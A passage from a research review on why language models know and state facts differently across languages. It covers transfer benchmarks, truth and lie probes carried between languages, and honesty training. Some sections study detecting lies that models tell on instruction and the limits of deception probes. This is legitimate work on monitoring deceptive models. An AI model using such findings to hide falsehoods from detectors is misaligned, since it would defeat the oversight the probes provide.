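Here h<sub>n</sub> is the hidden state at layer n (30 in Llama 2) and h<sub>N</sub> is the hidden state after the last layer. W is a table of numbers that describes how small changes in h<sub>n</sub> affect h<sub>N</sub>, and b is a fixed correction. The researchers estimated W and b separately for each language, using 25 correctly answered facts of each kind. The scaling factor β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the changes.

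| Llama 2 7B, accuracy (%) | English | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese | Average of the 11 languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.4 | 78.4 | 63.1 | 53.9 | 70.6 |
| With the shortcut | 85.1 | 81.2 | 70.5 | 61.4 | 75.3 |
| Translated into English and back | 81.4 | 47.8 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 52.3 |

Across all 12 languages, the shortcut raised Llama 2's accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%, removing about one error in six. It raised BLOOM's accuracy from 43.2% to 51.7%.

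But the shortcut improved English too, so Llama 2's average gap between English and the other languages shrank only from 10.8 points to 9.8. In BLOOM, English gained more than the other languages did, and the gap grew from 4.2 points to 7.7. Answering an English question doesn't require Llama 2 to turn an English answer into another language, so at least some of the benefit must have another source. The test also included the facts used to build the shortcut, and the researchers tuned β for each language to get the highest accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that the last layers introduce errors, but much weaker evidence that the change of language causes most of them.

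Translating the question into English and the answer back worked badly in most languages, though it helped in Chinese. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to mistranslated names. A tester who uses machine translation for the first check may therefore record that the model lacks a fact when the translation only got a name wrong.

### Facts that don't cross between languages

Facts such as a country's capital or official language appear in text in many languages, so a model may have learned them separately in each. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes factual recall, where the fact is present in text in the question's language, from knowledge transfer, where the model must draw on another language. Testing transfer requires facts that appeared in only one language in the model's training data.

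Chua and colleagues ran two early experiments on what they call the crosslingual knowledge barrier. In one, they translated each exam question and its four options into languages chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%. The bias against foreign options probably explains part of this drop, so the drop doesn't measure lost knowledge alone.

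In the other experiment, they fine-tuned open models on English texts about Harry Potter or about 200 invented authors, then asked the models about this material in several languages. The models did best in English, but they had also done so before this training, so training on the new facts doesn't account for the whole gap. The result still agrees with later work by Gaber and colleagues on invented facts.

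ECLeKTic tests the same thing in finished models, including commercial ones. Goldman and colleagues looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. One such article was about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Gemini wrote a question from each article, and people checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages. The final set has 384 questions, each in 12 languages, for a total of 4,608 items.

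The benchmark has two scores:

overall success = answers right in both the source language and the target language / all answers

transfer score = answers right in both / answers right in the source language

The source language is the language of the article, and the target language is the language of the question. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the share of questions that a model gets right in the source language. Testers can then separate facts that the model recalls in the source language but not in the target language from facts that it can't recall even in the source language.

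| ECLeKTic (%) | Right in both | Right only in the source language | Wrong in the source language | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 22.4 | 36.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 19.1 | 42.1 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 12.9 | 78.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 9.1 | 88.1 | 23.5 |

Goldman and colleagues published the Gemini 2.5 Pro scores in a later post on Google's research site. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (2025), Piratla, Jain and colleagues measured overall success at 51.3% for the same model and 50.9% for GPT-5.

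In every row, the model was wrong in the source language more often than it failed to transfer a right answer to another language. For the small open models, missing facts were several times as common as failed transfer. The exact split is uncertain because it rests on one answer per question in each language. A model's training data may also include a fact in a language that has no Wikipedia article on it, so true transfer may be lower than these scores suggest.

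**Has transfer improved?** The transfer score can rise merely because a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, whatever the language. Language makes no difference to it, but its transfer score is only 50%. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, avoid this by asking each question ten times in each language and fitting a line:

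t = ms

where s is the share of correct tries in the source language and t is the average share in the other languages. The slope m, which they call the HAT score, is 1 if the language of the question makes no difference.

In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, going from 20 billion to 120 billion parameters raised the transfer score from 53.5% to 61%, but m stayed at about 0.82. The larger model had learned more facts but was no better at transferring them between languages. Goldman and colleagues had seen something similar in Qwen 2.5, where the transfer score nearly levelled off at 14 billion parameters while overall success kept rising.

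Across 20 models, Bajpai and colleagues found that newer models had a median m of 0.97 in mathematics and 0.93 on exam questions that require reasoning, up from 0.90 and 0.75 for older ones. Newer models showed no such progress on ECLeKTic. Gemini 3 Flash did best across the three benchmarks, and the Gemini models did better on all three when allowed to think for longer.

**Names and scripts.** On ECLeKTic, m averaged 0.79 when the two languages shared a script and 0.62 when they didn't. In mathematics, the script made almost no difference. This suggests that names cause the gap, because a model must match them across scripts to recall a fact but can mostly ignore them when it solves a math problem.

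Piratla and colleagues tested this by leaving the names in the source language and translating the rest of the question. The change recovered 60 to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost outside the source language. A name in Hindi script is also a clue that the answer may be in Hindi text, so better recognition of the name may not explain the entire gain. Keeping the original names is still a useful addition to the second check because it needs only one more question.

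**Unsteady recall.** A model can have access to a fact and still answer wrongly. In Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly dates the founding of the organisation Kreeda Bharti to 1992. In other languages it is often wrong, but over many tries its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. Piratla and colleagues argue that the guesses of a model with no access to the fact would vary far more.

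Researchers asked each ECLeKTic question ten times per language and used a separate model to compare the average meaning of the answers. For about 90% of questions, the average over the other languages was indistinguishable from the average in the source language. They concluded that most of the gap between languages comes from answers varying between attempts rather than from missing knowledge.

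That conclusion may be too strong. A model that knows only roughly how old an organisation is could also produce guesses that average out near the right year. A method meant to make the answers vary less also closed less of the gap than the 90% figure might suggest. Adding five translations of the question to the prompt raised overall success from 40.2% to 45.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5, and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Asking an individual question ten times will show whether the right answer appears in any of the tries.

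**Hints and documents.** Testers can't inspect the layers of a commercial model, but they can measure how much help it needs to answer correctly. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints. Its overall success was 34.5% without a hint and 35.3% when the prompt suggested using knowledge from other languages. Naming the right language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. When the prompt included the relevant text in its original language, overall success reached 94.3%. The model could nearly always use a foreign text when given one, so most of its failures came from not recalling the fact.

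Smaller models also have trouble finding facts in the text they are given. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an English Wikipedia article and its counterpart in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They asked about facts that appeared only in the non-English article and were newer than the models' training data. Five larger models, including GPT-5.5, found the fact about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three open models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English.

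However, supplying documents doesn't ensure consistent answers. When Ki and colleagues changed the English article so that the two articles contradicted each other, the models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. Someone asking in Korean and someone asking in English could therefore get different answers from the same two documents.

### Changing which answer a model gives

Some facts have several correct answers, and a model may know them all but prefer different ones in different languages. In July 2026, Manev tested whether Gemma 3 12B could answer English questions as it would in Bulgarian, German or Spanish. He compared three kinds of intervention:

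- A persona prompt tells the model to answer from the perspective of people who speak the target language.
- Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states at one layer while the model is answering. Manev derived the list from pairs of answers, one that the model preferred in English and one that it preferred in the target language.
- Preference training adds a small set of new parameters and trains them to favour the target language's answer over the English one. One version learned from facts and another from everyday cultural situations.

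The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the English answers and those in the target language, for the version of the test with the most consistent results.

| Distance from the target language's answers | Bulgarian | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, unchanged | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Persona prompt | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Activation steering | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
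| Preference training on facts | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Preference training on cultural situations | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Every method brought the answers closer, and the improvements were statistically significant in Bulgarian and German but not in Spanish. The persona prompt did best in all three languages in this version of the test, but in another version it moved the Spanish answers further away.

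The methods differed more in their side effects. The persona prompt and preference training changed little on ordinary facts that needed no correction, but steering did much more damage. One steering setting made the answers worse for 182 Bulgarian subjects and better for 36.

Manev also wrote 50 multiple-choice situations per language in which one option fits the target culture and another fits an English-speaking one. The unchanged model chose the target culture's option 32.7% of the time. The persona prompt raised this to 86.0%, while steering (33.3%) and preference training on facts (32.7%) had almost no effect. The prompt had an advantage because it specifies whose perspective to take, whereas the other two methods used only a small set of facts. Still, the results show that the effects of those two methods did not carry over to these cultural situations.

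None of this shows that the new answers are more truthful. Manev measured how closely the English answers matched those in the target language, so a method that copied a Bulgarian error into English would have counted as a success.

The results suggest that the model already had the alternative answers and was selecting among them. On ECLeKTic, by contrast, a general hint to use other languages barely helped. A prompt can change which available answer a model selects, but it helps much less when the model can't recall the fact.

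### Which cause dominates

For small open models and little-known facts, the most common problem is that the model lacks the fact. Qwen 2.5 7B got 88% of ECLeKTic questions wrong even in the language of the article they were based on. Better recall across languages would help with few of these, so a developer would do more good by adding training text or giving the model a search tool.

Stronger models know many more such facts, so failed transfer makes up a larger share of their failures. It accounts for about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on ECLeKTic and a larger share of Gemini 2.0 Pro's. Names in another script cause many of these failures, and models often give the right answer in some tries but not others. Supplying documents largely solves the problem, unless they conflict with each other.

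Loss in the last layers matters most for well-documented facts that the model has already retrieved. The direct evidence comes from Llama 2, BLOOM and Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody has shown what share of errors this loss causes in today's leading models.

In the lowest-resource languages, the first problem may be that the model misreads the question. Neither ECLeKTic nor the set of facts used by Wang and colleagues covers languages such as Lao, where Qwen2.5-7B's false-premise scores suggested poor comprehension. In such languages, the translation check should come before any conclusion about knowledge or honesty.

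The cause also affects whether "I don't know" is an honest answer in Khmer when the model can answer correctly in English. If repeating the question, offering a list of options and inspecting the middle layers all fail to turn up the fact, "I don't know" accurately describes what the model can recall in Khmer. If the right answer ranks first in the middle layers, the model represents the answer but doesn't give it, so both "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer are hard to call honest.

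## Detecting falsehood from a model's internal states

A model's middle layers can contain the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. They may also contain a signal that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. If that signal were the same in every language, a developer could build a detector from English examples and use it to catch false answers in Khmer. Researchers have tested this by training probes in one language and applying them in another, with results that range from perfect to worse than guessing.

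### Training a probe in one language and testing it in another

Like the confidence probe that Kyriakou and colleagues trained on French, a linear probe for truth learns a list of weights w and a constant b from labelled examples in one language:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, and w · h is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching weight. A score above zero counts as "true". Researchers then score examples in a second language without changing w or b.

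The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If the weights learned from English also separate true from false in Khmer, the model probably marks the difference in a similar way in both languages, as the shared-space view predicts. If they don't, the signal may still exist in Khmer but lie along another direction, which a probe trained on Khmer could find.

A probe can also succeed or fail because of how statements are worded. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this with a classifier that uses only the words of a statement, not the model's hidden states. On most truth datasets, this classifier did little better than guessing. But when it was trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, it got every answer wrong, because the cues that had marked true statements now marked false ones. A probe on Llama 2 13B got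 only 7% right in the same test. Researchers testing a probe across languages could run the same check after translating the foreign examples back into English.

Probes are also trained on different labels. Some labels mark whether a question has a false premise, some whether the model's own answer is wrong, and some whether the model is lying on instruction. A result for one label doesn't automatically hold for the others.

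### Which layers and languages transfer best

Xiao and colleagues used their true-premise and false-premise questions in eight languages to train a linear probe for each layer and language. They trained each probe on the last token of the question, then tested it in the other seven languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. In Llama 3.1 8B, transfer peaked nearer the middle. It got worse again in the last layers of both models, and the pattern held in Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. This fits the account that the middle layers are the most alike across languages.

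Even at the best layer, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer. Probes from every language did worst on Khmer, whereas probes trained on Khmer did about equally well on all languages. Xiao and colleagues infer that the features a Khmer probe relies on also exist in English, but that an English probe relies on some that Khmer lacks. The asymmetry may also arise partly because probes for low-resource languages were less accurate in their own language to begin with, and so had less accuracy to lose in others.

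### Mean shifting

Xiao and colleagues then tried to improve transfer by moving one language's hidden states towards another's. Mean shifting adds the same list of numbers to every hidden state in the tested language:

Δμ = μ<sub>source</sub> − μ<sub>target</sub>

h′ = h + Δμ

where μ<sub>source</sub> is the average hidden state in the probe's language and μ<sub>target</sub> the average in the tested language.

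Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. In English, a question with a true premise is at (2, 0) and one with a false premise is at (−2, 0), so the average is (0, 0). The probe classifies a premise as true if the first number is above zero. In Khmer, the same two questions are at (7, 3) and (3, 3), so the probe classifies both premises as true. The Khmer average is (5, 3), so Δμ, the English average minus the Khmer average, is (−5, −3). Adding Δμ moves the Khmer questions to (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the probe then classifies both correctly.

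Now suppose that in Lao the two questions are at (5, 5) and (5, 1). The average is again (5, 3), and shifting moves them to (0, 2) and (0, −2). The first number is the same for both, so the English probe can't distinguish them, even though they differ in the second number.

The table shows average accuracy for probes transferred between English, Thai and Chinese. Shifting helped most in the early layers. Shifting worked almost as well when the averages came from unrelated questions in each language, so it doesn't need translations.

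| Accuracy in the other languages (%) | No shift | Averages from parallel questions | Averages from unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 53.1 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Layer 5 | 66.3 | 78.9 | 77.9 |
| Layer 17 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| Layer 18 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

With a linear probe, a shift adds the same amount, w · Δμ, to the score of every question in the tested language, so it can't change the questions' ranking or the AUROC. The improvement at layer 4 therefore came entirely from a better threshold. Before the shift, the probe was already ranking many of the questions correctly, although its accuracy of 53% looked like guessing. Anyone who reports only accuracy may conclude that a probe found no signal when its threshold was in the wrong place.

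### Linear projection

Linear projection can turn and stretch the hidden states as well as move them. It needs the same training questions in both languages:

W = argmin<sub>W</sub> ‖X<sub>source</sub> − X<sub>target</sub>W‖²

h′ = hW

Each row of X<sub>source</sub> is the hidden state for one question in the probe's language, and the matching row of X<sub>target</sub> is the hidden state for its translation. W is the table of numbers that brings the rows of X<sub>target</sub> as close as possible to those of X<sub>source</sub>. In the Lao example, W could turn the difference in the second number into a difference in the first.

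With a few hundred parallel questions, linear projection recovered nearly all the accuracy lost in transfer, while mean shifting left part of the gap. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for Khmer (88.2%) came from a probe trained on Malay and applied to projected Khmer states, and the best for Lao (86.6%) came from a Thai probe. Both beat probes trained in the language itself, though picking the best of many layers and languages favours combinations that scored well by chance.

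This success is weaker evidence for a shared signal than it seems. Because W comes from a least-squares fit, scoring a projected Khmer question with an English probe gives the same result as fitting a new linear probe to the Khmer training questions, with the English probe's scores as targets. The English probe had already learned the right labels for those questions, so the new probe is in effect trained on labelled Khmer translations. Linear projection therefore shows that Khmer hidden states contain a readable signal, but only the unchanged and shifted probes can test whether that signal has the same form as in English. The method is still useful in practice, since translating a few hundred labelled questions is cheap.

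### Detecting lies in five languages

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports the most favourable result, though it studied lies instead of false premises. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered questions about capital cities in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, either truthfully or under a role-play instruction to give a false answer. Nyoma described each hidden state by its similarity to the states for 48 neutral English prompts, then trained a probe on the English examples alone. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 in each of the other four languages.

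The prompts for lies were longer, so Nyoma padded the honest ones with filler until both averaged 72.9 tokens. The scores didn't change, which rules out length as the explanation. But only the lies came with a role-play instruction, so a probe that detected a request to play a game, in whatever language, would also score 1.000.

Some evidence counts against this. When Nyoma trained a probe on role-play lies and tested it on lies told to win a bluffing game, the average AUROC within the same model was 0.87. However, the test didn't also change the language. A direct check would use the same role-play instruction in every language but have the character tell the truth half the time.

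*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) also reports that probes trained in English or Hindi transfer well to Hinglish, a mixture of the two. AUROC ranged from 0.876 to 0.991 across three models, and the Hindi probes transferred better than the English ones. The English probes even did better on Hinglish than on English, where their AUROC was at most 0.84. Falsehoods may have been easier to detect in the Hinglish examples, perhaps for reasons unrelated to truth.

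### Detecting wrong answers in lower-resource languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, found much weaker transfer. They tested two Mistral and two Llama instruct models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Their detector was a small neural network that used the model's internal state at the last layer, as it produced the first token of its answer, to predict whether that answer was wrong.

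| Average AUROC over four models | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, trained in the same language | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Capitals, trained in English | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Capitals, trained in all five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Science exam, trained in the same language | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | – |
| Science exam, trained in English | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.62 | – |

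*All capitals figures are for detectors that use the output of the attention step. The last row is approximate, because it comes from the published percentage drops.*

On questions about capitals, the English detector did little better than guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Detectors trained in those languages reached 0.70 or 0.71, compared with 0.80 in English, so the signal was still present. The models' own accuracy fell far more steeply, from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu.

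Datta and colleagues use an invented example to show how this can happen. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 on some scale and right ones around 5. In Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and right ones around −10. The two groups are perfectly separated within each language, but a detector trained in English would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer.

Training the detector on all five languages together recovered most of the lost performance. Datta and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of training data in each language is enough, but their pooled detector was trained on about 2,000 questions about capitals per language. It also did no better than detectors trained on a single language, so the English examples seem to have added little. It is still unclear how well 50 or 200 Urdu questions would work.

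The exam results suggest why transfer failed on capitals. In Bengali, the English detector scored about 2 points lower than a Bengali one on science questions, but 15 points lower on capitals. An exam answer starts with A, B, C or D in every language, while the name of a capital starts with a token in the language of the question, often in another script. The last layer prepares the next token, so a detector trained on that layer probably picks up features of the language along with signs of error. Xiao and colleagues also saw transfer decline in the last layers. Repeating the capitals test on middle layers would show how much of the loss comes from using the last layer.

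### English and Arabic in six models

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, July 2026) tested how well a detector transferred between English and Arabic, in both directions. Six models answered 772 TruthfulQA questions in each language, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. The detector used token probabilities and measures of how much the hidden states and attention patterns changed from layer to layer, rather than the hidden states themselves.

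The researchers also rescaled each measure separately in each language. Arabic token probabilities were generally lower than English ones, so without this step the detector might have treated ordinary Arabic answers as doubtful. Like mean shifting, the rescaling needs no labels in the tested language.

| AUROC | Allam 7B | Silma 9B | Phi-4-mini | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
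| Trained and tested in English | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Trained and tested in Arabic | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| English to Arabic | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Arabic to English | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Other Arabic questions to Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 and Aya, the English detector did about as well on Arabic as one trained in Arabic, and with only about 190 test questions, the small differences could be chance. In Silma it scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Alansari and colleagues note that the detector transferred worst in Silma and Allam, the two models built mainly for Arabic. They suggest that broader multilingual training brings the two languages' internal signals closer together, but two models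 are too few to establish this.

The last row of the table shows that a change of questions, as well as a change of language, can lower a detector's score. Training on a different set of Arabic questions lowered Allam's score even further than training in English did. It made little difference in Silma, so the change of language more likely explains Silma's lower score. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) likewise found that truth signals lost accuracy between datasets. The English–Arabic comparison avoided this problem by using parallel questions.

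### Why the results differ

| | Nyoma | Datta and colleagues | Alansari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector looks for | Lies told on instruction | Wrong answers | Wrong answers |
| Languages other than English | Russian, Chinese, Spanish, German | German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | Arabic |
| Part of the model | About two-thirds of the way through | Last layer | Changes between layers, and token probabilities |
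| Main control | Equal prompt length | Detectors trained in each language | Rescaling by language, second Arabic dataset |
| AUROC from English | 1.000 | 0.52 to 0.62 on capitals | 0.43 to 0.78 |

Lies told on instruction are easier to detect than mistakes, because the instruction to lie is part of the text the model processes, while a mistake may leave no sign in the model's hidden states. Even within English, detectors of wrong answers scored only about 0.7 to 0.8 in most cases, so a perfect score in another language was not to be expected.

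Transfer also depends on the choice of languages. German lost least in Datta and colleagues' test on capitals, and Nyoma's languages all have plenty of training text. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) found a similar trend for probes that detect grammatical errors, which transferred less well the more two languages differed (a correlation of −0.66 across 272 pairings of 17 languages). But differences between languages can't be the whole explanation, because transfer between English and Arabic, which differ greatly, worked well in three of the six models in *CrossHallu*.

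These studies support a partly shared signal in the middle layers, at least among high-resource languages. None of them tested whether a detector of wrong answers trained on English works on the middle layers in a language like Lao. Until someone does, developers should check an English detector against labelled answers in every language where they will use it.

### Rotating claims towards their English counterparts

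Probes only read a model's hidden states, but in *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) changed them to see whether the model's own verdicts would improve. They tested eight instruct models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,500 claims. Half of the claims were false, and the set included claims such as "Colorado shares border with Wyoming". The claims were in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The model's verdict was its preference for TRUE over FALSE as the next token.

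Their method, RoSh, moves the hidden state for a claim towards its English counterpart:

h′ = (h − μ<sub>target</sub>)R + μ<sub>English</sub>

The formula subtracts the language's average, applies a rotation R and adds the English average. The researchers chose the R that brought 750 claims closest to their English versions. In the Lao example, subtracting the average gives (0, 2) and (0, −2), and a quarter-turn clockwise gives (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which the English probe classifies correctly. RoSh applies the formula at up to three layers while the model is judging a claim, without changing the model's weights.

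On the 750 claims not used for fitting, average AUROC outside English rose from 0.820 to 0.853, compared with 0.870 in English. (The paper's main table gives 0.823 and 0.859, apparently because it leaves out one model's poor Arabic results.) About two-thirds of the improvement came from the two smallest models. In Arabic, Llama 3.2 3B went from 0.523, close to chance, to 0.841. Most of the larger models had already been within 0.03 of their English scores.

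| Change to the hidden states | Average AUROC outside English |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift and rotation (RoSh) | 0.853 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| RoSh fitted on scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

For the scrambled-pair control, the researchers matched each Arabic claim with a randomly chosen English one before finding the rotation. This left both sets of hidden states and their averages unchanged, and removed only the information about which claims meant the same thing. AUROC dropped to 0.621, so moving Arabic states towards English ones in an arbitrary way doesn't reproduce RoSh's benefit.

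The control is weaker evidence about which features of the pairing matter, because a wrong rotation damages the hidden states much as a random one does. Nearly three-quarters of the claims are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. Pairing each claim with a different one of the same kind and truth value would show whether RoSh has to match individual facts or only the kind of claim and its truth value.

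An unrestricted linear map, similar to Xiao and colleagues' linear projection, made the verdicts worse. This is compatible with their result because a probe needs the map to preserve only one direction, whereas in RoSh the rest of the model has to use the altered state. A rotation preserves all distances, but an unrestricted map fitted on 750 examples can distort or delete information that later layers need.

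Ahmad and colleagues also trained a probe in each language and compared it with the model's verdicts. The probes scored 0.935 in English and averaged 0.910 in the other languages, while the verdicts scored 0.870 and averaged 0.823. By this measure, slightly more than half of the gap in verdict scores between English and the other languages comes from a weaker signal in the hidden states, and the rest comes from the model using that signal less. RoSh can repair only the second part, because a rotation adds no information.

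### What a readable signal doesn't prove

A probe can find information that the model never uses. One test is to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Nyoma's lie direction separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but adding it to the hidden states of an honest answer made the model produce incoherent text instead of a plausible lie. Subtracting it from the hidden states of a lie didn't restore the truth in any of eight cases.

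RoSh does better on this kind of test, because changing the hidden states changed the verdicts. But it rotates the whole hidden state, including whatever represents the language, the topic and the instruction, so it doesn't isolate truth. The verdict was also a single English word, whichever language was being tested. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't extend to open-ended answers, so the results don't show that Llama would write a more truthful paragraph in Arabic.

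It is also hard to know what a probe has learned to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes for deception, all tested in English, were partly specific to one type of lie. A probe that detects invented facts in Hindi might therefore miss misleading half-truths in Hindi. The kind of probe used also affects the conclusion. In work on which language a model uses internally, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) found that two kinds of probe gave systematically different results, with one showing a weaker bias towards English.

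This limits what probes can show about honesty. In Arabic, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.871, while the model's own verdicts were near chance. The model may represent the claims as true or false but fail to say so, which would make its verdicts dishonest by the definition used here. But the probe was trained on 750 labelled claims, so it may have learned other clues from the labels, as with the probe for unsolvable mathematics problems. An English probe that worked in Arabic without adjustment would be better evidence, because it couldn't have learned Arabic clues from labels. To show that the model was contradicting its own judgement, a researcher would also have to change only the signal the probe detects and find that the verdict changes with it.

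## Training for honesty in English and testing the transfer

Probing leaves a model unchanged, so to find out whether honesty training in English affects what a model writes in Khmer, researchers have to train the model and then test it in Khmer. No published study seems to have done this with all the necessary comparisons, but several come close enough to be informative.

### The experiment that would answer the question

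Take a base model whose pre-training text included both English and Khmer. Give it just enough English instruction training to answer questions, then make three copies and train each one differently:

1. The first copy gets English honesty examples, which pair questions it knows with answers and questions it doesn't know with admissions of ignorance.
2. The second gets the same number of English examples, of similar length and format, that have nothing to do with honesty.
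3. The third gets Khmer translations of the honesty examples.

All three copies and the original are then tested in English and Khmer on parallel questions that appeared in none of the models' training data. As in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), the original model's answers determine which questions count as known, here separately for each language.

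The copy trained on unrelated data is the control. It matters because ordinary fine-tuning can also change how readily a model declines. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that it can erode abstention. The share of the possible improvement that English training delivers in Khmer is then

transfer = (B<sub>unrelated</sub> − B<sub>English</sub>) / (B<sub>unrelated</sub> − B<sub>Khmer</sub>)

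where each B is the bluff rate on Khmer questions after that kind of training. Suppose the original model bluffs on 80% of the Khmer questions it should decline. The rate falls to 70% after unrelated training, 50% after English honesty training and 30% after Khmer honesty training. Transfer is 20/40, or 50%. Without the control, English honesty training would get credit for a fall of 30 points, although 10 of them had nothing to do with honesty. The tester also has to report needless abstention.

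The experiment should also test the model on English questions about subjects absent from the honesty training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also cites work in which abstention training generalised poorly from one subject area to another. If a model trained on history questions still guesses at chemistry questions in English instead of abstaining, we can't attribute the same failure in Khmer to the change of language. Other skills need checking too, because in Du and colleagues' 81 fine-tuning runs, English data improved some skills in Tamil and damaged another.

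### Truthfulness before and after post-training

Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested the base and instruct versions of six models on the same TruthfulQA questions, so their results show how truthfulness differed between the two versions in each language.

| Truthful according to the judge (%) | English, base | English, instruct | Basque, base | Basque, instruct | Basque gain / English gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
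| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 | 79.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.2 | 75.9 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 71.0 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 | 66.2 | 37.1 | 47.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.7 | 84.0 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 113% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.0 | 82.9 | 40.4 | 68.1 | 75% |

Llama 3.1 70B started at almost the same level in both languages, then gained 31 points in English and 3 in Basque. On its own, this result would strongly support the language-bound view.

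The rise in Spanish was also small, from 62.5% to 66.2%, but this comparison is misleading because only 77.5% of the base model's Spanish answers were informative. If all the uninformative answers counted as truthful, just 40.0% of the base model's Spanish answers were both truthful and informative, and the true gain could be as much as 26 points. Basque is a fairer comparison because 97.6% of the base model's Basque answers were informative, close to the 99.1% in English.

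Human ratings of Llama 3 70B allow the same correction for both versions, which gives these minimum figures.

| Truthful and informative (%), 100 answers each | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34 | 25 | 30 | 31 | 45 |
| Instruct | 64 | 63 | 59 | 54 | 39 |

After post-training, scores in Spanish and Catalan rose about as much as in English, and scores in Galician rose somewhat less. Scores in Basque fell by 6 points, which could be chance in a sample of this size.

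These comparisons are only suggestive. Llama's post-training included some multilingual data (about 3% of Llama 3's example conversations), and Spanish examples may explain some of the Spanish gain. Poor Basque may explain the Basque result, since Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that several base models had trouble understanding Basque questions. But comprehension wasn't always the problem. The base models understood a Basque question about what happens if you cut an earthworm in half well enough to repeat the myth that you get two earthworms.

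The Gemma models show that a large gain in Basque is possible. The judge was itself a Gemma model, but a Llama judge gave Gemma 2 27B's Basque answers nearly the same score (74% against 73%). On the multiple-choice measure MC2, however, Gemma 2 27B's gain in Basque was only about a third of its gain in English. Without knowing how much Basque each developer used, we cannot tell whether Gemma's honesty training transferred better or Gemma knew more Basque.

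### Training on TruthfulQA in one language

A cleaner design trains one model on one language at a time. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) did this with nine instruct models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They used four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, in eleven languages. Each run trained a model on a few hundred examples from one benchmark in one language, then tested it on all four benchmarks in every language. The split between training and test questions was the same in every language, so no model was tested on a translation of a question it had trained on.

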